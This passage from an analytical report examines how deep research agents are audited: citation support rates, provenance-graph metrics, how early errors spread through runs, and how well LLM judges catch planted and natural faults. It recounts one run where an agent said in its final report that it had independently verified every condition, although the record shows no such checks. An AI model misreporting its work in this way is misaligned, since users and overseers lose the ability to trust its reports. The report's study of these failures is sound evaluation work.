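Other numbers in the table are also hard to accept. Perplexity's reports contained about 30 statements each, and the study classed about seven of them as relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, only one report in six contained a relevant statement with support. Yet each report had about six citations, and the judge accepted 58% of them, or three to four. Nearly all the accepted citations would have to belong to statements that the study classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. For GPT-5's deep research mode, relevance, source necessity and citation thoroughness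 are all 87.5%, and the rate of unsupported statements is 12.5%. It would be a strange coincidence for different measures to match like this over 303 questions. GPT-5 was also the judge and might have favoured its own reports.

These figures are more than a year old. *Deep FinResearch Bench*, from April 2026, found that between 10% and 20% of claims in investment reports could not be verified from their citations. That looks better than most of the *DeepTRACE* results, but the two tests used different questions, agents and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show that agents have improved.

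*Cited but Not Verified*, from May 2026, is closer to *DeepTRACE* because it follows the links in deep research reports. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* summarises its finding as the previous section did: links usually work, but factual accuracy is weaker. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites the same study for the claim that generated references frequently fail on link validity, relevance and factual accuracy. Only the *KLM* summary matches what the study found, but an automated judge that compared only topics would accept both.

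*AgenticFinBench* shows that checking for hallucinated claims can change which agent ranks first. It scored each system against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and then scored it again with a penalty for hallucinated claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Eight configurations had hallucinated claims in at least 16.5% of their responses, while four GPT configurations had them in 3.1% or fewer.

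Random variation can't easily explain such losses, since repeated evaluations of the same configuration had a standard deviation of only 0.26 points. The scores of neighbouring ranks may still be too close to tell apart. A report can get full marks for a wrong figure if the rubric only requires it to state "the change in turnover".

### A record built for checking

Most of these problems arise because the checker has to work out afterwards which evidence belongs to which claim. Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent record this in a provenance graph while it works. The graph has three kinds of node. A source node holds an address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. A reasoning node holds an inference and the name of the model that made it. A claim node holds a statement and its location in the report. Each link shows whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite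 for another, and a supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1.

In the turnover example, the lists of leavers and staff would link to a reasoning node containing the two divisions, and that node would link to the claim. A reader could then find the calculation without searching the whole run.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily people can audit a report. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that someone can trace back to sources:

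PCov = |{*c* ∈ *C* : π(*c*) is complete}| / |*C*|

*C* is the set of claims and π(*c*) is the part of the graph that leads to claim *c*. The paper doesn't define "complete" precisely, so two auditors could disagree about whether a path with a missing calculation is complete.

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims:

PSnd = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1[*v*(*c*, *s*) > τ]

*P* contains every pair of a claim *c* and a source *s* that it cites. *v* is the strength of entailment, τ is a threshold that depends on the field, and the bracket counts 1 if *v* exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. This formula has the same weakness as *DeepTRACE*. The turnover claim would have a complete path, but both of its pairs would fail, so its soundness would be zero. To fix this, the formula would have to test the claim against all of its sources and reasoning steps together. The graph already stores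 both.

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses:

CTran = |*D*| / |*K*|

*K* is the set of source pairs that contradict each other, and *D* is the set of conflicts that the agent detects and reports. An agent that retrieved ten conflicting pairs and reported four would score 0.4. Someone has to find all ten before the score can be calculated, and an agent that never retrieved the dissenting studies has no conflicts to report.

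Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim:

AEff = (1/|*C*_sample|) Σ *T*_c

*T*_c is the number of minutes spent checking claim *c* using its part of the graph and the cited sources, and *C*_sample is a representative sample of claims. Lower values are better. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating the time automatically by counting the steps and sources in the path. This estimate makes sense only for claims with complete paths, because a claim without any source has no steps to count and would look like the quickest to check.

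### The example of one in three and one in four

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a question about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches documents before answering. The question is whether it makes long answers more accurate than relying on the model's memory. An imaginary agent finds four sources and makes three claims:

- Retrieval raises accuracy by 14% to 18%.
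- It is the preferred design for all factual tasks.
- The improvement holds across model sizes and subjects.

Only one of the three claims, the 14% to 18% gain, can be traced, so provenance coverage is 0.33. The report discloses none of the conflicts in the evidence, so contradiction transparency is 0. Provenance soundness is 0.25, but the paper gives two explanations for this number. According to the caption of its diagram, one of four claim–source pairs exceeds a threshold of 0.5, which fits the formula. According to the text, one of four claims has a complete path, but there are only three claims, and provenance coverage is the metric for complete paths.

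The score for contradictions doesn't fit its definition either. The formula counts disagreements between sources, but the caption lists two sources that contradict claims. In the caption, the transparent version of the report scores 1.0 for revealing one contradiction, about model size. If both of the original contradictions count, revealing one would score 0.5.

The transparent version scores 1.0 on all three measures with the same four sources. A graph can show that a claim about "all factual tasks" has no support, but it can't supply that support. The agent must have narrowed or replaced the claim, so the improvement comes partly from a more cautious report. Both systems are hypothetical, and the scores are illustrations, not measurements of actual reports.

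*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a system for reporting statistical analyses in which a program fixes each claim in a ledger before the model writes any prose. A claim can enter the ledger only if every pointer to its evidence leads to a real stage of the analysis. Each entry includes the numbers, the direction of the effect, how strongly the model may word the claim and which phrases it must not use. In one example, an analysis found 10,041 connections, but only eight remained after adjustment for body mass index, so the model may use cautious language but not the phrase "independent obesity effect". The ledger addresses overstatement as well as missing citations, but it still relies on whoever sets the limits to read the statistics correctly.

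### Checking the paper that proposes the measures

The same procedure works on Rasheed and colleagues' own citations. Two entries in their reference list have the same preprint identifier. One is "ResearchRubrics: Auditing the Citation Integrity of Deep Research Agents" by Anjali Sharma, Christopher Lin and others. The other is "ResearchRubrics: A Benchmark of Prompts and Rubrics For Evaluating Deep Research Agents" by Manasi Sharma, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and others. The paper appears under the second title in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

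The mistake affects the argument a little. Rasheed and colleagues say in their introduction that their position agrees with efforts to audit citation integrity directly, and they cite the entry with the confirmed title. But *ResearchRubrics* describes more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for factual grounding, sound reasoning and clarity. Factual grounding is related to citation integrity, but the claim fits the unconfirmed title much better than it fits the actual paper.

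Several nearby citations have similar faults. The paper cites the entry with the unconfirmed title for ReportBench, another benchmark, and cites ReportBench's own entry for Google's DeepSearchQA. It also cites a 2023 preprint for a statement about OpenAI using o3-mini to summarise and audit reasoning, although OpenAI released o3-mini in 2025. Each of these citations leads to a work on a related subject, so checking only that the references exist would reveal little.

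The figures on failure rates need more care because Rasheed and colleagues describe them in three different ways. They cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, for rates between 41% and 86.7%. In one passage, they say that the rate depends on the system's architecture and the complexity of the task. In a diagram caption, they apply the same range to systems "without persistent memory". Later, they call these execution failures and say that the failures depended partly on whether the system stored its constraints persistently.

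These descriptions don't mean the same thing. A range of failure rates across different systems and tasks doesn't by itself show whether a lack of memory caused the failures. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without memory, and Rasheed and colleagues describe no such comparison in Cemri and colleagues' study. The range therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a provenance graph would reduce failures.

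Checking a claim against its source can't detect an error in the source itself. The abstract of *DeepTRACE* says that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, but the paper's table gives a minimum of 50.3% for the deep research modes. If a report quotes the abstract's range, a claim checker would label the claim "supported".

### Objections to provenance records

Rasheed and colleagues answer four objections to their proposal.

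| Objection | Their reply | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Better models will suffice | Readers need to trace even correct claims | The evaluation of The AI Scientist |
| Logs are enough | Logs record actions but not reasons | The same evaluation |
| Graphs cost too much | They can save money and reduce checking | Studies of graphs used to solve tasks |
| Checking is slow | It prevents longer delays later | No timings |

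The reply about better models is stronger in logic than in evidence. However good the model, a reader who wants to know where a turnover figure came from needs a link to its source. Rasheed and colleagues say that current systems forget on both open and proprietary models, but they cite Beel and colleagues, who tested only GPT-4o. The results from *AgenticFinBench* partly favour the objection, since the configurations with the fewest hallucinated claims all ran on recent GPT models. If false claims become rare enough, readers may reasonably check fewer claims. They would still need links for important ones, and a low rate of false claims on finance questions may not carry over to other subjects.

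The AI Scientist's unexplained efficiency claim is consistent with the reply about logs. But the reasoning nodes in a graph would hold the model's own written reasoning. Readers could question the reason it states, but that may not be the real reason. Logs are also sufficient for some checks. For example, an auditor can use the raw results to check whether the agent ran all four values of *k*, without any account of its reasoning.

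In their reply about cost, Rasheed and colleagues cite work in which storing a task as a graph made agents cheaper and more successful, and other work in which graph-based memory helped models combine facts. Those graphs help an agent find an answer, whereas a provenance graph has to record the support for every claim, including conflicts, and none of the cited results measures the cost of that. Rasheed and colleagues also say that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim, but they give no source. A program can look up a link that quickly, but testing whether a passage entails a claim usually requires a language model, which takes longer and, as the tests of judges show, is often wrong.

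They argue that a short check saves more time than it takes, because a false report can mislead later work. That is plausible, but they measure neither the delay nor the saving. The works they cite as critical of continuous checking include one whose title describes a pipeline for verifying provenance and another on checking AI agents while they run. Judging by their titles, both works seem to present such checks rather than oppose them.

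Measuring audit effort would settle most of this, since the proposal is worthwhile only if graphs let people check reports faster. Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort in minutes but report no timings. The nearest figures from other papers don't measure how long checking takes. *DeepFact* gives experts' accuracy, and *DeepTRACE* reports that its annotators were paid $25 an hour but not how long each decision took. The 2,800 hours of human labour behind *ResearchRubrics* went into building a benchmark.

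If checking a claim took three minutes, a report with 142 statements would take about seven hours to check, far longer than most agents need to write one. A reader would probably check a sample instead. But if 5% of the claims were bad, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one bad claim only 64% of the time. The reader would do better to start with the claims the conclusion depends on. A provenance graph could help the reader find them if it also linked the conclusion to the claims that support it. In the current definition, claims have no outgoing links, so the graph can't show that one claim depends on another.

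## How early errors spread, and how auditors locate them in the record of a run

Checking a report claim by claim shows which sentences lack support, but not how they got into the report. Dozens of steps earlier, the agent may have accepted something it shouldn't have and then built on it.

Suppose the agent researching the four-day week loses the requirement to compare firms that adopted it with firms that kept five days. It then accepts a study of a single company where turnover fell after the change, and notes that "the four-day week cut turnover by reducing burnout". The study couldn't show this because it had no comparison group. But the agent treats the note as a finding, and its next thirty searches are about burnout. The report ends up with a long chapter on burnout. Nearly every sentence in the chapter has a sound citation, so correcting the one bad citation would leave the chapter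 in place. The lapsed constraint led to an unsupported claim, which led to objective drift.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a real run that went wrong in a similar way. The agent had to find the total points in a snooker match, given conditions on both players' scoring, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. Early on, it settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship without checking all the conditions. It looked up when Zhao Xintong had turned professional, found 2016 and counted that condition as met. But the condition was about the loser, and Zhao won that final. The agent then ran several more searches on the referee without reconsidering its choice of match.

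An agent may keep an early error even after it encounters evidence against it. In another of their cases, an agent treated a partial description of a painting, which didn't mention bananas, as a complete list of the fruit in it. Later the agent searched for the arrangement of "pears and bananas" in the same painting, which should have made it doubt the list, but it concluded that the question was mistaken.

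### Why errors do not simply multiply

A simple calculation suggests that long runs should usually contain an error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Real runs differ from this because errors cluster and because agents correct some of them. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured both effects in 2,518 runs by agents that repaired software, operated a computer through a terminal or analysed biological data. The software agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For the terminal agents, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

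When errors cluster, more runs contain none, and the remaining runs contain more errors each. If every software run followed those rates, the long-run share of wrong steps would be 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or about 4.8%, where 0.030 is the chance that a wrong step follows a correct one and 0.596 is the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. If errors were independent at 4.8% per step, about 25% of runs with 28 steps, the average for software runs, would contain no errors. With clustering, the figure is 0.97²⁸, or about 43%.

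Rahman and colleagues interpret the pattern as one error causing the next. That is probably part of the explanation, but a hard task would also produce clusters of errors, because it makes every step more likely to fail.

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Software agents failed to notice the mistake in their own reasoning steps in 76% of cases, but they recovered 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but recovered only 19% of the time. Agents analysing biological data, the work closest to research, tended neither to notice their mistakes nor to recover, but there were only 102 of those runs. The researchers call their findings on recovery directional, and the paper still has unfilled placeholders where some of those findings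 should go.

An agent that searches the web gets less help noticing an early error than a programming agent does. A program built on a false assumption often crashes, but a search for "how the four-day week reduces burnout" returns pages about burnout even if the four-day week doesn't reduce it.

About 43% of the failed runs, however, had no single step at which they went wrong.

### Measuring errors across a whole research run

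*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* looks for such chains in web research. It introduces DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 queries meant to provoke errors. The researchers ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate queries and kept the 75 on which their automated checker found the most errors. They added 25 unanswerable questions, which they made by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable one.

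The results therefore don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Because the selection used the checker's own scores, it may also have favoured queries on which the checker raised false alarms.

The benchmark covers research agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. The checker splits each request into its separate conditions, called sub-queries, and each run into actions and claims. It then calculates six scores.

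| Error | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Claims without support in the record / all claims | 9.8% to 15.1% |
| Misattribution | Claims that only an uncited document supports / all claims | 7.5% to 21.4% |
| Neglected constraints | Sub-queries that no action addressed / all sub-queries | 4.2% to 28.5% |
| Deviating actions | Actions that depart from the request / all actions | 0.4% to 3.9% |
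| Propagation | Actions built on an earlier false claim / all actions | 0.2% to 1.8% |
| Ignored evidence | Penalty / estimated worst penalty | 0.10 to 0.48 |

The paper adds neglected constraints and deviating actions together to get a score for failures of intent:

*H*_I = |*A*_deviation| / |*A*_total| + |*Q*_total \ *Q*_executed| / |*Q*_total|

*A* stands for actions and *Q* for sub-queries, and the backslash subtracts the sub-queries the agent addressed from the full set. The two fractions have different denominators, so their sum isn't a share of any single total. In a run with five constraints and 150 actions, one neglected constraint adds 0.2 to the score, while one deviating action adds less than 0.007. The separate figures are more informative. OpenAI's agent neglected the fewest constraints (4.2%) but had the most deviating actions (3.9%), while Google's neglected 18.8% of constraints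 and had the fewest deviating actions (0.4%).

The benchmark counts a constraint as neglected only if no action in the entire run addressed it, so neglect is also different from a lapsed constraint. If an agent applied the date limit in its first ten searches and ignored it in the next fifty, the benchmark would record no neglect. The range of 4% to 28% therefore covers constraints that the agents apparently never took up, and is almost no evidence of how often they stopped applying one.

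The unanswerable questions test constraints in another way, because an agent can answer them only by relaxing a condition. Google's agent rejected none of the 25, even though the researchers ran each question twice and accepted a correct response from either run. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of them, but it answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly.

The score for ignored evidence may help explain why early errors survive. The checker groups similar passages that the agent retrieved and gives a penalty for each group that the agent didn't use:

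*P* = *S* × *N* / *R*

*S* is the number of passages in the group, *R* is its rank by relevance, and *N* is the number of less relevant groups that the agent did use. Suppose three passages report that turnover rose, and their group ranks second in relevance. If the agent ignored that group but used ten less relevant ones, the penalty is 3 × 10 / 2 = 15. The checker adds up the penalties and divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible result.

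Agents drew disproportionately on material from early in the run. Among the most relevant groups, they also ignored 83.6% of the small ones, compared with 74.4% of the large ones. Agents are probably more likely to ignore a correction for both reasons, since it often comes late and from a single page. But an agent that already has a well-supported answer may be right to make little use of later pages, and the score doesn't separate this from wrongly ignoring them.

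#### How well the checker works

The researchers tested the component that verifies claims on two sets of labeled claims. It was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, which uses Wikipedia, and 87.3% of the time on SciFact-Open, which uses scientific abstracts. The lower figure is probably the better guide to research reports. The name of the small model that makes the first pass includes FEVER as one of its training sets, so it had an advantage on that test.

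No labelled dataset exists for the other components, so two annotators checked 20 runs containing about 8,800 actions and claims. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.83). The researchers revised the checker's instructions after each round, and the share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%. The annotators apparently reviewed the same 20 runs each time, so the 4% figure may understate the discrepancy rate on new runs.

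The final grade doesn't quite fit the figures either. The checker reached the top level of the audit, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per run. But 4% of 8,800 items is about 350 discrepancies, or 18 per run.

#### Rare propagation with large effects

The paper attributes agents' failures especially to propagation, yet by its own measure propagation is "relatively rare", affecting fewer than 2% of actions. These statements are partly compatible, for three reasons.

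The measure counts only actions. In the four-day-week run, it would count a search based on the false claim about burnout, but not another claim the agent derived from it. The researchers study links between claims separately, with a graph that connects an earlier error to a later one if the first entails the second or if an action relies on the first.

The audited runs averaged about 155 actions. At that length, even the 1.1% rate for Google's agent would mean almost two propagated actions per run.

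The rate also gives every action equal weight, even though one search based on a false premise may determine what the agent reads for the next hour and another may have no effect on its later work.

The graph gives some evidence that propagation is central. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. But the first error in a chain comes before the others, so we would expect these errors to fall early anyway. When one false claim entails another, the agent may also have only repeated itself. To show that propagation is central, the researchers would have needed to test whether correcting an early error improved the rest of the run, which they didn't do.

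They tested whether a better model would help by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent. Their measure of late propagation hardly changed (43.4% and 42.7%). They conclude that the cause is the agent's workflow, though the test covered only one agent and 20 queries.

### Following a claim through the record

An auditor looking for the origin of an error has to distinguish it from ordinary exploration, which includes failed searches and wrong guesses. A wrong guess does no harm if the agent drops it.

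Wang and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks on 465 short-answer search tasks, which gave 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, meaning stretches of work with one local goal, such as checking the referee in the snooker match. Two language models proposed which spans contained errors, and human experts confirmed or changed the labels. A span counts as an error only if it introduces, relies on or finalises an unsound judgement that affects the answer.

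By this standard, 67.7% of the runs contained an error, including 97.3% of those with a wrong final answer and 36.9% of those with a right one. About half of all the runs must therefore have ended with a wrong answer.

In one successful run, the agent had to find the title of an essay from clues about its author, including that she had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A subagent reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched, but the record shows no searches by that subagent, and several of the talks it listed weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent adopted the claim and said in its final report that it had independently verified every condition. Because the title was correct, a user who checked only the answer would have come to trust an agent that probably hadn't done the checks it claimed.

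Errors were much more common when agents made decisions than when they searched. The experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. The gap is partly due to the definition of an error, which covers commitments but not exploration. It still suggests that an auditor with little time should start where the agent made decisions.

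The dataset's 18 types of error include goal drift, omitted constraint checks and unsupported commitments, which closely match the three failures this report covers. Gaps in evidence were the most common, but runs with rarer faults, such as a missed check or an early fixation on one candidate, were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

#### The ledger, the support check and the dependency trace

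DRIFT, the auditing system that Wang and colleagues propose, follows claims instead of judging each span separately. It first reads the whole trajectory and writes a ledger, in which each entry has six parts:

*c* = (*a*, *i*, *b*, *U*, *τ*, *σ*)

Here *a* is the claim, *i* the span that introduced it, *b* the first span where it affected the work, *U* the later spans that used it, *τ* its type and *σ* its status, such as tentative or finalised. For the four-day week, an entry might look like this:

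| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The four-day week cuts turnover by reducing burnout |
| Introduced | Span 4, as a possible explanation |
| First affected the work | Span 5, where the agent plans searches about burnout |
| Used again | Spans 6, 8 and 12 |
| Type | Evidence |
| Status | Finalised |

DRIFT then checks how well the trajectory supports each claim that affected the work, and rates the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. The company study has no comparison group, so it gives the claim weak support at most. DRIFT doesn't mark an error for a weak rating alone, because the agent might have treated the claim with suitable caution.

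Finally, DRIFT traces how the agent used the claim. It would mark spans 5, 6, 8 and 12, where the agent treated the explanation as established, but not span 4, where it was only a possibility. These steps follow the way such errors develop. Examined alone, span 8 would look like a reasonable search about burnout.

To test DRIFT, the researchers selected 1,000 trajectories with clear errors and called the set TELBench. They compared DRIFT with a plain prompt that asked the same model to read each trajectory and list the error spans. In the table below, both false alarms and missed error spans lower F1.

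| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT improved F1 for every model, and most of the gain came from the ledger. General-purpose coding agents given the same task did little better than the plain prompt, and sometimes worse. But the plain prompt may have been a weak baseline, because its instructions favored a small number of flags and allowed the model to return none, although every trajectory in TELBench contains an error.

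Finding the first error remained hard. The trajectories averaged 12 spans, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. DRIFT was right 20% to 24% of the time overall, and 7% to 12% of the time on the 400 harder trajectories. In the snooker run, most models given the plain prompt flagged the span that confused winner and loser but missed the earlier choice of match. With Claude or DeepSeek as the underlying model, DRIFT found all four error spans.

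The distinction matters when repairing a run. If the auditor flags only the confusion about Zhao, the agent may look up the loser's career instead and continue with the wrong match.

DRIFT used about three times as many tokens as the plain prompt with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, and almost five times as many with Gemini. This is still a small number compared with the tokens used in a long research run.

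### How far to trust a language model as auditor

Every stage of DRIFT depends on a language model's judgement, as do most of the detectors in earlier sections. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, tests such judges by planting errors. An editing model introduces one error at one place in a research agent's trajectory or report and leaves the rest unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked that each error was present, that the original lacked it and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

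The benchmark has 472 such pairs: 140 with faults in reasoning, 132 with faults in the use of tools and 200 with faults in the report. In the main test, the judge scores the two versions separately. It succeeds if it gives the original a strictly higher score:

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*S*(original) > *S*(altered)]

*S* is the judge's score, and the bracket again counts 1 when the condition holds. These are the results for some of the 14 judges:

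| Judge | Reasoning | Use of tools | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |

No judge exceeded 55% in any of the three areas. The best judge for one area could be poor in another, so a developer can't choose a judge by its overall reputation. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, had the best score for reasoning faults but detected only about a quarter of the faults in tool use.

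The test measures whether a judge's score responds to a single fault, and it counts a tie as a failure. A judge that gave both versions 8 out of 10 would get no credit, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning almost certainly reflects ties, since a judge that guessed would sometimes have been right. Whether scores respond to single faults matters when developers use them to train agents or filter reports, but a judge that misses a fault when scoring a whole report might find it if asked about the passage directly. *Time to REFLECT* found that judging individual steps or passages worked better than scoring everything at once.

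Planted faults also differ from natural ones in their effect on later steps. The edit leaves those steps unchanged, so a planted false claim doesn't lead to the searches and conclusions that a natural one would, and a judge can't use them as clues. But the unchanged steps may contradict the altered one, which could make the fault easier to notice.

Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on natural errors, using a benchmark of 1,423 human-labeled agent runs. The judges had to identify the exact step where the first mistake occurred.

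| Kind of run | Weakest judge | Strongest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 7.2% | 26.8% |
| Terminal work | 22.7% | 32.3% |
| Analysis of biological data | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The judges did best on biological data, where the runs were much shorter. They were often close to the right step. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the failed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. An approximate location may be enough for a person reviewing a run, but an automatic system that returned to the wrong step could keep the error and discard sound work.

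The researchers say that deciding whether a run contains an error at all is far easier, citing best F1 scores of 69.9 for software and 88.2 for terminal work. But a judge that flagged every run would do almost as well. It would score 67.5 on software, where 306 of the 600 runs contained an error, and 85.7 on terminal work, where 541 of 721 did. Only one of the six judges beat that baseline on software. The best terminal score is higher mainly because a larger share of those runs contained errors.

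The judges also erred in opposite directions. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with errors, but about four in ten of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. Switching from one judge to the other could therefore greatly change an agent's apparent error rate, even if the agent stayed the same.

### Whether finding errors improves the results

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. They report that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges. They then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task.

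| Benchmark | Single attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, terminal work | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench, biological data | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The improvement on BixBench is notable because Scout had no training on that kind of work. Scout rated each finished attempt by how likely it was to be correct, and the researchers kept the highest-rated one. The gain therefore comes from recognising a good attempt, which doesn't require locating the errors in the others. The researchers didn't send an agent back to its first mistake, and no agent learned from an earlier run, so the experiment doesn't show that locating an error improves later runs, although the paper's title might suggest it does.

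The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose almost as well as Scout (77.4%), and one agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of the tasks in a single attempt.

Choosing among several attempts costs more in research than in these benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each project $3,000 for model use, so five attempts would cost up to $15,000. The attempts could also share a fault. If all five plans omit the comparison with five-day firms, even the best attempt will lack it.

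Returning to the first mistake would mean redoing less, since the agent could keep the sound work from before it. In the four-day-week run, the harness would restore the state at span 4, add the missing constraint and continue from there. Success depends on the auditor finding the right span, which DRIFT does less than a quarter of the time, and on the agent using the correction well, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study often struggled to do.

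### When the provider shows only part of the run

All these audits depend on the record of the run. Wang and colleagues ran their agents themselves and had the logs, but users of a commercial research agent see only what the provider displays. DeepHalluBench therefore reconstructed runs of commercial agents from the text and links on the providers' web pages. Grok's page doesn't show the agent's plans, so Grok has no scores for neglected constraints, deviating actions or propagation. The graph of how errors spread covers only the agents from Google, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the others show too little of their intermediate work.

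Readers can easily mistake a missing score for a good one. An agent that displays less also gives the checker fewer chances to find errors, so comparisons between providers partly measure how much each one discloses.

Gaps in the record can create false alarms too. DeepHalluBench counts a claim as fabricated if nothing in the recorded evidence supports it. If the agent read a page that the interface didn't list, a claim well supported by that page alone will look invented. Similarly, in the essay case, the subagent may have made up its search, or the log may not have recorded it.

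Even a full list of steps may leave out what the agent read. In the TELBench test, the plain prompt averaged fewer than 6,000 input tokens per trajectory, including the instructions, with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. That is too short to contain the full text of many web pages, so an auditor would often have to rely on the agent's account of a source.

The first error an auditor can see may not be the first one that occurred. In the four-day-week run, if compaction removed the comparison requirement and the provider doesn't show the compaction summary, the auditor will see the agent accept the company study and will record that as the original error. The auditor can't tell whether the requirement was missing from the agent's context or the agent overrode it. To find out, the auditor would need the summary, the instructions to any subagent and the model's context when it accepted the study.
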